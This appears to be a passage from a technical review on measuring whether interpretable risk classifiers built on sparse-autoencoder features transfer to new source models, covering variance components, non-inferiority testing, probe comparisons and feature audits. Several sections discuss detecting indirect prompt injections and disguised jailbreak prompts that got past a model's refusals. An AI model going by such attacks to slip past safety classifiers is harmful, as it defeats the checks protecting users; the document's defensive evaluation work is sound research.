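Suppose a pilot study of sensitivity gives variances of 0.0025 for models, 0.0016 for styles, 0.0009 for annotators and 0.12 for items, and that all the interactions are zero. The first three correspond to standard deviations of 5, 4 and 3 percentage points. The item variance is what one would expect for a yes/no result with an average of 0.86, since 0.86 × 0.14 is about 0.12. With 3 models, 4 styles, 10 annotators and 1,000 items,

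standard error = √(0.0025/3 + 0.0016/4 + 0.0009/10 + 0.12/1,000) = 0.038

| Models | Styles | Annotators | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 300 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.026 |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the error, because models account for 58% of the variance in the first row and items for only 8%. A researcher who counted only the items would calculate a standard error of 0.011 for the first design and 0.0035 for the second, and would wrongly conclude that the extra labels had made the result three times as precise. Ten models with 300 items give a smaller error than three models with 10,000.

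Treating the four styles as fixed removes their term and reduces the error in the first row to 0.032. This narrows the claim to those four styles without improving the classifier.

Interactions matter less for the average than for a particular use of the classifier. If the model × style variance were 0.0036, the standard error in the first row would rise only from 0.038 to 0.042, because the term is divided by 12. But an operator uses one model at a time and may see mostly one style, and the standard deviation of sensitivity across combinations of model and style would rise from 0.064 to 0.088.

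The formula also treats the items as independent, which they aren't when eight models answer the same prompts. In the study with 800 responses, suppose that 0.02 of the item variance comes from differences between base prompts. Items then contribute √(0.02/25 + 0.10/800), or 0.030, to the standard error, compared with 0.012 for 800 independent items. Using 100 base prompts in one style each would reduce this to 0.018 with the same number of responses. However, each style would then have different prompts, so comparisons between styles would be less precise.

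Cost also affects the best design. If preparing a new source model costs as much as labelling *k* risky responses, the smallest error for a given budget comes from

risky responses per model = √(*k* × *V*ᵢ/*V*ₘ)

With *k* = 100 and the variances above, the answer is about 69, and researchers should spend the rest of the budget on more models. This design is best for estimating the average, but it gives only a rough result for each model, with a standard error of about 0.042.

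### What crossed studies found in 2026

The published variance components come from studies of LLM judges and other ratings, not interpretable risk classifiers, so their percentages don't carry over directly. They do show which factors can matter.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested what happens when researchers add items without adding judges. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 95% confidence interval should contain the right value in about 95% of samples. Intervals from one LLM judge with one prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around the estimate from that one judge and prompt.

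Messing also had three LLM judges label 141 responses from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements between judges about particular items added 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and repeated calls, at 120 times the original cost, would cut it by only another 5%. Three judges are very few for estimating a variance, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them, so no single judge was responsible.

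On MMLU, a set of exam questions scored with an answer key rather than a judge, differences between questions contributed most of the error, so adding questions was the best way to reduce it. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot because the largest source of error differs from task to task. One MMLU prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers to it broke off. Messing excluded this prompt, but including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. One badly broken style could have a similar effect in a transfer study, so researchers should decide in advance which styles to include.

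Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out how large a benchmark must be to compare systems. Two systems that the same judges score on the same items benefit or suffer equally from a strict judge, so strictness cancels out of the comparison. A judge's preference for one system doesn't. With *V*ₛᵧₛ for the variance between systems and *V*ₛᵧₛ₊ⱼ for the interaction between systems and judges, the reliability of a comparison with one judge and unlimited items is

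highest possible reliability = *V*ₛᵧₛ/(*V*ₛᵧₛ + *V*ₛᵧₛ₊ⱼ)

More items can't raise this limit. For questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the limit was 0.60 with nine judges, including an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, it was 0.80. To reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions, Anand would need 25 judges like those in the larger panel but only five like those in the smaller one. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the researchers say which judges they could have chosen.

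Better instructions helped even more than better judges. On matched questions, replacing a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own guide, scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to three. Anand's paper is a preprint by one author, and the data are available only on request, but the limit follows from the algebra. The same limit applies when comparing two risk classifiers on one source model. More responses from that model can't show whether the better classifier would still do better on another model.

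Human raters can have the same problem. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives an extreme case from a task unrelated to risk, in which three annotators rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators account for 22.1% of the total variation, and differences between the models for 0.7%. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. Leaving out one annotator changed the winning model in two of three cases.

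Repeating calls to the same judge helps much less than adding new judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian essays three times each. Differences between judges made up 16.7% of the variance, disagreements between judges about particular essays 14.3%, and differences between repeated calls 7.8%. The judges' average scores differed by as much as 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although their correlations with the human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56). Averaging several calls made a judge more consistent but did not reduce its bias. Anand likewise found that one call per item was best at every budget, and also describes how stored answers can hide the variation between calls. The judges at first seemed perfectly consistent because the service that ran them had stored their first answers and returned these for 99.8% of the repeated calls.

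The studies disagree about the size of three-way interactions. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of maths lessons on several aspects of teaching, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation in error and the choice of prompt for about 2%, though the prompt estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 58%. The interaction of model, aspect and transcript accounted for 19%, and that of model, prompt and transcript for 14%. Changing the model or prompt mostly changed which lessons the ratings got wrong, without making them better overall. Messing, by contrast, found the three-way interactions negligible. If a risk classifier behaved like the lesson ratings, it could be equally accurate on two source models but fail on different prompts for each.

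### Testing against a minimum

Researchers often treat the lack of a significant difference in accuracy as evidence that a classifier transfers to a new setting, but a small study can miss a serious loss. Suppose a classifier catches 45 of 50 risky responses from familiar models and 40 of 50 from a new one. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 24. With very little data, a researcher using this test would nearly always conclude that the classifier transfers.

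A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the classifier. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the lowest acceptable performance, such as a sensitivity of 0.80.
2. Calculate a one-sided 95% lower bound for the performance in the new setting.
3. Conclude that performance holds only if the lower bound is above the minimum.

If the classifier catches 172 of 200 risky responses from the new model, its sensitivity is 0.86 and the lower bound is about 0.82, so it passes. If it catches 43 of 50, the sensitivity is the same but the lower bound is 0.78, so it fails. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.86 needs about 200 to 250 risky responses to have an 80% chance of passing. If only 1.5% of the model's responses are risky, the study has to collect more than 13,000 responses to get that many. It also needs a separate test of the false positive rate, because a classifier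 that flags everything has perfect sensitivity.

Researchers should base the minimum on what an operator can tolerate. They can also express it as the largest acceptable loss, such as 5 points below the original result. An equivalence test is similar but sets limits in both directions, and the whole interval has to lie between them. Gringras set limits of 2 points either way before collecting data. Two of the scaffolds lowered average safety by 0.8 points, a statistically significant difference that was still within the limits.

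Sunkavalli tested whether a judge's agreement with human scores stayed within 0.02 after an update. For the change from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the result was inconclusive, with a 90% interval from −0.013 to +0.030. The interval included zero, so there was no clear difference, but it also extended past the 0.02 limit, so the two versions were not shown to be equivalent.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, offer an alternative to these tests. They analyse the results from many datasets together and calculate the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent. Researchers still have to decide beforehand how small a difference must be to have no practical importance.

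### The average model and the next model

A classifier can pass the test for the average model and still be unreliable on the next one. Suppose its sensitivities on six source models are 0.78, 0.82, 0.87, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91. The mean is 0.86 and the standard deviation, *s*, is 0.05. With *K* models,

95% interval for the mean = mean ± *t* × *s*/√*K*

95% prediction interval for a new model = mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*K*)

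For six models, *t* is 2.57, so the interval for the mean is 0.81 to 0.91 and the prediction interval for a new model is 0.72 to 1.00. The earlier meta-analysis formula has a slightly larger multiplier, 2.78, which would lower the bottom of the prediction interval to 0.71. If the minimum is 0.80, the researchers can claim that the classifier meets it on average, but not that it will do so on the next model. The estimated chance that the classifier will score below 0.80 on a new model is about 16%.

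Testing more models would not remove this risk. It would narrow the interval for the mean, but if the true standard deviation is 0.05, about 12% of models would still be below 0.80. The researchers would have to improve the classifier or accept a lower minimum.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity is normally distributed across models. That can't be exactly right, since sensitivity can't exceed 1 and the upper limit is already 1. Repeating the calculation on the log-odds scale gives a range of 0.68 to 0.95. The lower limit, which is the one that matters for safety, drops by 4 percentage points.

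It also assumes that the error within each model is negligible. With 50 risky responses per model, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.049, so the six models might not really differ at all. One can correct for this by subtracting the sampling variance:

true variance between models ≈ *s*² − 0.12/*n*

Here *n* is the number of risky responses per model. With *n* = 500, the corrected standard deviation is 0.048, close enough to 0.05. The cheapest design for estimating the average uses 69 responses per model, which would be far too few for this purpose.

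Finally, the calculation assumes that the six models are a random sample from the population the claim covers. But researchers almost always choose models because they are popular, affordable or easy to run, rather than at random.

### Too few models, related models and the worst result

Six models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary. If the standard deviation across six models is 0.05, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.03 to 0.12. With three models, it runs from 0.03 to 0.31, which is too wide to be of much use. Gringras, also using six models, estimated the reliability of a single safety score across the four benchmarks at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. When a factor has so few levels, it is better to treat it as fixed, report every result and make no claim about the wider population.

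Related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose that 0.0015 of the model variance comes from differences between families and 0.0010 from differences within them. Six models from six families give a standard error of √(0.0025/6), or 0.020. Six models from two families give √(0.0015/2 + 0.0010/6), or 0.030, about the same as three unrelated models. After correcting for how the judges used the scale, Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them. Researchers should add a family term to the mixed-effects model, or at least choose new models from families not yet in the study.

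For a company that will use one particular model, the worst result may matter more than the average. But the lowest of many results is partly due to chance. If a classifier's true sensitivity were 0.86 in all 32 combinations of model and style, and each had 50 risky responses, the lowest observed value would typically be about 0.75. Researchers should therefore report the worst result with the number of groups and the size of each, and retest the worst group on new responses.

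A mixed-effects model can correct for some of the bad luck by moving each group's result towards the overall mean:

adjusted result = *w* × group's own result + (1 − *w*) × overall mean, where *w* = *V*ₘ/(*V*ₘ + 0.12/*n*)

With *V*ₘ = 0.0025 and 50 risky responses, *w* is 0.51, so a model with an observed sensitivity of 0.76 gets an adjusted value of 0.81. The adjusted value is a better estimate for a typical model, but it can hide a model that really is worse than the others, so reporting both figures is safer.

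To claim that the classifier works on every model in a study, researchers can require it to pass a separate non-inferiority test on each one. If its true performance is below the minimum on even one model, the chance that it wrongly passes every test is at most 5%. But if a good classifier has an 80% chance of passing on each of eight models, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all eight is only 17%. Raising that to 80% requires a 97% chance on each model, which takes many more risky responses.

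Researchers disagree about whether to treat the chosen models as a random sample. Song and colleagues treat their seven language models as representative of a larger population, although four of the seven are versions of ChatGPT. Messing argues that researchers usually pick judges on purpose and should treat them as fixed. For source models, the answer depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether a classifier works on the three models it runs doesn't need to generalize beyond them. Claims about future models involve a wider population, which no sample of existing models can fully represent because developers change how they train models.

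New versions of familiar models can also differ greatly. In Sunkavalli's study, the update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. Updating the language model that marks a readable classifier's features could have a similar effect. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change took about 100 essays. An operator could likewise run the classifier on a fixed set of labelled responses before each update.

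## Whether readable features help a classifier transfer

Supporters of interpretable classifiers claim that they transfer better, because a feature that people can name, such as "asks for a weapon", should mean the same thing in text from a new source. They also claim that the classifiers' failures are easier to find, because a person can see which features produced a wrong verdict. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a readable classifier might make more mistakes than an opaque one on a new source and still be quicker to repair.

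Most of the evidence compares linear classifiers on SAE features with linear probes on the raw activations of the same host model. Both compute a weighted sum of their inputs, but only the SAE features have names. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of readability, because an SAE also loses some of the information in the activations.

### A fair comparison with an opaque baseline

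To test the first claim, researchers have to give the opaque baseline the same training data, held-out groups and tuning effort. Fomin compared a raw-activation probe with two opaque classifiers trained on different data. When the probe and Llama Guard each flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% and the probe caught 63.9%. Llama Guard was trained to moderate conversations, while the probe's training data included many injections, so these differences mostly reflect what each was trained to detect. The second baseline, Prompt Guard 2, flagged only 0.4% of benign prompts. At that rate, it caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%.

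A stricter design comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who call it the "quiver of arrows". It measures what SAE features add to the methods a practitioner already has:

1. Tune several ordinary methods on a task.
2. Pick the method with the highest AUC on validation data.
3. Record that method's AUC on test data.
4. Add classifiers on SAE features to the list of methods and repeat the first three steps.

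The difference between the two test results is the benefit of having SAE features. The test data play no part in choosing the method, as with the second hold-out. Mei and Ma likewise used only unaltered prompts to choose their classifiers' features, weight penalty and threshold.

### SAE features and raw activations in *When Benchmarks Lie*

Fomin's main experiment gives both kinds of classifier the same data and leaves out the same datasets.

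| Host model | Measure on held-out datasets | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw probe used layer 31 and the SAE used layer 27, but the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. A raw probe on layer 27 was 82.3% accurate, slightly better than the one on layer 31.

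One dataset, BIPIA, accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 points in the accuracy gap on that host. It supplies 15,000 of the 105,000 prompts, and the SAE classifier got 26.1% of BIPIA's prompts right, compared with 63.1% for the raw probe. The SAE classifier was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 datasets, although often by less than a point. It did much worse on several other sets of attacks, including Mosscap (65.2% against 79.4%) and LLMail (58.4% against 71.4%).

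The result on Gemma may be due more to thresholds than to features. The raw probe had a higher AUC on Gemma (0.920) than on Llama-3.1-8B, but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower, which suggests a poorly placed threshold. Fomin reports only accuracy, not AUC, for the SAE classifier on Gemma, so the SAE features may not have ranked prompts any better than the raw activations did.

Fomin also tried a small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC on held-out datasets was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. A simple formula can therefore transfer better than a more flexible one, even when its inputs aren't readable features. Someone who finds that a short list of readable features transfers well should check whether an equally simple classifier built on unreadable features does too.

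### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the first claim far more broadly, but mostly on tasks unrelated to risk, such as recognising front-page headlines. They used 113 datasets, working mainly with Gemma-2-9B and using Llama-3.1-8B as a check. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. They compared this with five baseline methods that used raw activations, including logistic regression and a neural network.

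With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. This can happen when a method does well on validation data by chance. SAE features also did not meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce (as few as two), when one class was rare, or when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

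For eight datasets, the team also tested on inputs that differed from the training data, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Validation data from the original distribution can't show which method will perform best on such inputs, so the team compared one SAE classifier with logistic regression on raw activations. The SAE classifier often transferred worse.

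An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE features, but on a single dataset and against a weaker baseline. They used the highest activation of each SAE feature anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 datasets, SAE features won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But when they also let the raw-activation probe learn which tokens to weight most, the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had therefore depended on a baseline that used less of the text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, team members Subhash and Josh describe the results as "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

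Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with linear probes on a task much closer to risk classification, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. The SAE features did worse, which was part of why the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Fomin's result on Llama-3.1-8B, published a year later, agrees with theirs, but the Gemma result is a reason to doubt that probes always do better.

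### Answerability and refusal

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether a model's activations show whether it can answer a question from the information given. They searched Gemma 2's SAEs for single features that predicted this on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and compared them with linear probes. On new SQuAD examples, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. Much of that gap may come from comparing one feature with a probe that has thousands of weights.

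Neither the SAE features nor the probe transferred consistently. Both did well on equations with missing variables, at least when reading a late layer. Some SAE features did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the features did badly on yes/no questions. An earlier layer contained good features for three of the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. A risk classifier can therefore leave out a useful SAE feature because the training data gave no reason to select it.

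The most favourable result for SAE features comes from Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They identified seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B that strongly affect whether the model refuses. They trained one classifier on these features and another on the raw activations, using harmless and openly harmful prompts. The test set combined openly harmful prompts with disguised ones that had got past the model's safeguards. The classifier trained on refusal features scored an average of 0.86 on Gemma and 0.75 on Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the one trained on raw activations.

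However, the scoring counts "harmless" as the right answer for the disguised prompts, because the model had complied with them. The experiment therefore tests whether a classifier can predict the model's refusals rather than recognise harm. Subtracting the published scores for disguised prompts from 100% gives the share that each classifier would have flagged.

| Host and inputs | Openly harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged |
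|---|---|---|
| Gemma, raw activations | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma, refusal features | 88% | 15% |
| Llama, raw activations | 97% | 97% |
| Llama, refusal features | 83% | 34% |

If used to detect risk, the classifier built on refusal features would have been much worse at catching disguised requests. The raw probe on Llama may flag nearly everything, though, and we can't tell from the figures because all these test prompts are harmful. The study supports the narrower point that features chosen for their effect on refusal predict refusal better than a probe trained to recognise harmful prompts does. Before using such features in a risk classifier, researchers need to decide whether they want to predict the model's behaviour or the danger of the request.

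### How a well-named feature can fail

In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, which another language model described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its description was accurate for English, the training language, but didn't show whether the feature would work in other languages.

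The team also tested whether irrelevant features caused the poor transfer. They had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by how well each description fitted the task, then kept only the best. On two datasets, this raised AUC on the changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the original drop. On a third, the paper prints an increase of 0.077 but takes it as a sign that the task needs all eight features, so AUC probably fell. Removing features with implausible descriptions therefore fixes only a small part of the problem, because features with plausible descriptions can also fail to transfer.

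A probe can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces this failure to host models that represent more concepts than their activations have numbers. Suppose a host model's activations consist of two numbers, and each concept adds a fixed amount to each number. A harmful request adds (1, 0), computer code adds (0, 1) and fiction adds (−2, −1). The training data contain harmful requests involving code, at (1, 1), and harmless fiction about code, at (−2, 0). A probe that flags a prompt when the first number is above 0 separates these perfectly. But it misses a harmful request written as fiction, which lies at (−1, −1), even though both concepts appeared in training.

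An SAE that had learned the three directions correctly could recognise (−1, −1) as a harmful request plus fiction. This is the best theoretical reason to expect SAE features to transfer better, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues for improving sparse methods instead of abandoning them for linear probes. But it also reports that current SAEs fail on new combinations.

Opaque classifiers can also fail on new inputs. Kramár and colleagues conclude that changes in the data remain a difficult problem for both probes and LLM classifiers. The evidence therefore shows that naming the features is not enough to make a classifier transfer, but not that opacity itself helps.

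### Coefficient retention

Fomin's measure for finding features that depend on one dataset is called coefficient retention. It compares a feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the data with its weight when each dataset is missing:

*r*ⱼ = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾/*w*ⱼ over all datasets *i*

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* when the classifier is trained on all the data, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 overall, and weights of 1.9, 0.2 and 1.8 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, so its retention is the smallest of these, 0.10. Nearly all of the feature's weight depended on the second dataset.

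Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 SAE features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. Gemma is also the model where SAE features were more accurate than raw activations, so a higher share of shortcuts did not coincide with lower accuracy relative to the raw probe.

The share depends strongly on the cutoff. On Llama, it rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. At 0.5, it ranges from 25% of the top 20 features to 43% of the top 200. The figures are better for comparing features within one classifier than for estimating how much of that classifier is spurious.

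Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts appeared at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in benign ones, so they would have looked useful in a simple count. But one kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav, a mixed dataset, was left out. Measuring how much weight a feature keeps can therefore reveal that it depends on one dataset, which comparing the two classes would not.

Some features will have low retention by chance, however, because the formula takes the worst of 18 results. If each hold-out had an independent 2% chance of halving a feature's weight at random, about 30% of features would count as shortcuts. The real weights are fairly stable overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between the weights with and without a dataset, but a cutoff still needs a control. Researchers could leave out random sets of prompts of the same sizes as the datasets and compare the retention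 scores. Only a larger drop in retention than the random sets produce would be evidence that a feature depends on a dataset.

Removing the Llama shortcuts lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets by 0.1 point, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC changed more on individual datasets, rising 2.8 points on deepset and falling 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin explains the small overall effect as the result of other features carrying the same information, and so does not attribute the losses on new datasets to the shortcuts.

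### Correlated features and unstable weights

Weights can change a great deal without affecting predictions if two features nearly always occur together. Suppose a classifier has one feature for "role-play" and another for "fictional character", and every training text has both or neither. Then these three rules give identical scores:

2 × role-play = 1 × role-play + 1 × fictional character = 2 × fictional character

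When two features nearly always appear in the same texts, the training data can't distinguish between them. Which one gets the weight depends on the fitting method's penalty on large weights and on the few texts that contain only one of the features. Leaving out a dataset can therefore move the weight from one feature to the other.

| Dataset left out | Role-play | Fictional character | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
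| None | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| First | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Third | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The retention of "role-play" is 0.1, as in the earlier example, but the sum of the two weights never changes, so a text with both features gets the same score from all four classifiers. Fomin's cutoff would label role-play a shortcut, and removing it would do no harm because the other feature could replace it after refitting.

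The instability matters for transfer if features that occurred together in the original data occur separately in a new setting. A text with role-play but no fictional character scores 2.0 under the first rule in the table and 0.2 under the third. The original data does not show which score is better.

Penalties on the weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours weights of 1 and 1 over weights of 2 and 0, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A penalty on their absolute sizes is 2 in both cases. Mei and Ma used a mixture dominated by absolute sizes, which gives penalties of 1.9 for the even weights and 2.0 for the uneven ones, so even a small difference in the data could outweigh the advantage of even weights. Researchers can also group features that usually occur together and calculate retention for the sum of their weights. This works best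 if the features are on the same scale.

### Whether failures are easier to find

The living-room feature illustrates the second claim. Because the team had a single feature to examine, they could translate the phrase into 15 languages, and they found that the feature activated most strongly on the English version. A probe with thousands of unnamed inputs would have shown the same drop in AUC, but the team would have had no obvious input to examine.

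SAE features also helped the same team find a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation. It worked because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the team ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The readable features made the flaw convenient to find, but the team could have found it with the probe too.

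Behavioural tests can find failures without readable features. Tsatsos ran probes on benign prompts that sound harmful, and this was enough to reveal the probes' many false alarms. None of these studies gives one team of auditors the features and another only the classifier's scores, then counts the failures each finds in the same time. Such an experiment would test the second claim directly.

Feature explanations can also hide irrelevant features behind plausible ones. Fomin gives the example of a role-play prompt in plain English that asks about explosives. The SAE classifier gives it a probability of 0.896 of being malicious. The two largest contributions come from features named "toxic roleplay" (15.89) and "harmful AI responses" (13.44), which seem reasonable. The third comes from "non-English/encoding" (10.79), and the ten largest also include "garbled characters", "multilingual" and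 a feature about minors. None of these last four features fits the prompt.

The ten contributions add up to about 59.7, but a probability of 0.896 corresponds to a total score of only 2.15. The remaining features and the constant, which the list omits, must therefore have contributed about −57.5. Each of the ten contributions is also larger than 2.15, so setting any one of them to zero, even "garbled characters", would have let the prompt pass if nothing else changed. Listing only the largest contributions makes a close verdict look secure. A useful explanation should also include the negative contributions and the total.

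Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention, so that dataset-dependent features move down the list. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved down had much lower retention than those that moved up, but the formula guarantees a gap of this kind. Fomin did not test whether people find the new explanations more helpful and leaves that to future work.

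### A feature-level audit

An audit of a readable classifier can look for the cause of a failure one feature at a time. The groups might be source models, prompting styles or annotator pools. The audit has three steps:

1. **Check detection.** Have people mark each feature in a sample of texts from every group, without seeing the classifier's output. Compare the marks with the detector's and calculate sensitivity and the false positive rate for each feature and group.
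2. **Compare weights.** Fit the weights separately in each group, using the human marks where possible so that detection errors don't distort them. Put a confidence interval on each weight and combine features that usually occur together.
3. **Edit the text.** Add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible, then have annotators label both versions without knowing which is the original. Include control edits of similar size that leave the feature alone.

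The toy classifier from the first section shows how to read the results. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | Detected, model A | Detected, model B | Weight, A | Weight, B | Risky labels that become safe after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a dangerous item | 95% | 70% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 44 of 50 |
| Gives ordered steps | 97% | 96% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1 of 50 |
| Encourages the act | 90% | 91% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 20 of 50 |

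The first feature matters equally in both groups, but its detector misses more cases in model B's outputs. Because the feature has a weight of 3, the extra misses lower the average score of responses that name an item by 0.75. The developers need to improve the detector but can keep the weight. The second feature's detector works, but the feature predicts risk only in model A's outputs, and changing numbered steps into a paragraph almost never makes a response safe. Using numbered steps is a habit of model A's writing that happened to accompany harmful answers, so the developers should redefine the feature or drop it. The third feature passes all three checks, although removing encouragement often leaves other harm in place.

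Step 1 is harder for SAE features, because no one knows for certain what they should detect. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Auditors can label whether the description applies to each text and measure how well those labels predict the feature's activation, including on texts where the feature is only weakly active. If the labels predict activation poorly, the description is wrong, even if the feature is useful.

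An audit of 50 features at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms by chance, even if no feature differed between groups. It is therefore better to use one set of texts to find suspicious features and another to confirm them. Any feature that the developers revise after the audit needs to be tested again on new held-out texts.

### What correlations cannot establish

When a readable classifier flags a text, its formula shows exactly how much each feature contributed to the score. It doesn't show that the feature makes the text risky, or that the feature affects whether the host model complies. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

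Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, organise such evidence with a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use refusal as their example:

- **Association:** certain activations go together with refusal. This supports the claim that someone could predict refusal from them, but not that the model uses them to refuse. An earlier part of the model might affect both.
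- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a causal claim for the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the model has no other way of refusing or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt with which the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse. This is a claim about a single case and requires assumptions about everything else that stayed the same.

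A classifier's weights, accuracy and retention all belong to the first level. Retention shows that a correlation survives when one dataset is missing, which makes the correlation more dependable but doesn't establish a cause. Yeo and colleagues reached the second level by reducing the activity of features for harmful topics and measuring the effect on refusal features. Activity in the refusal features fell by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they changed a much larger set of random features. Some of the features that affected refusal in Llama had descriptions with no obvious connection to it, such as "references to advertising and promotional content", so an auditor who chose features by name would have left them out.

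Editing a text, as in step 3 of the audit, is also an intervention. It can show that annotators object to a feature, as the counterfactual edits for Annotator Policy Models were meant to do, but it doesn't show how the host model works internally. Changing an activation can show what the model does with a feature, but not whether annotators consider the text dangerous. For a risk classifier, evidence about the text is usually more relevant because the reference label depends on the text and not on the host.

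Another limitation of SAE features is that they aren't unique. Several different sets may reconstruct the same activations about equally well. One SAE might have separate features for violence and fiction, while another trained on the same activations might have one for violent fiction and one for other violence. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions don't settle which set is right, since they can score highly even on random structure.

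Classification doesn't require a unique set. If someone replaces two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with their sum and difference, a new linear classifier can produce exactly the same scores:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ = ((*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2)(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ((*w*₁ − *w*₂)/2)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The verdicts are identical, but the features and weights a person would read differ. High accuracy therefore can't confirm that a classifier's features are the right ones. Researchers can test this by training several SAEs from different random starting points and checking whether the explanation for a verdict stays the same.

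Overstatement appears to be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that readers could interpret about half of them more strongly than the evidence supports. Their pilot study relied on judgements about verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

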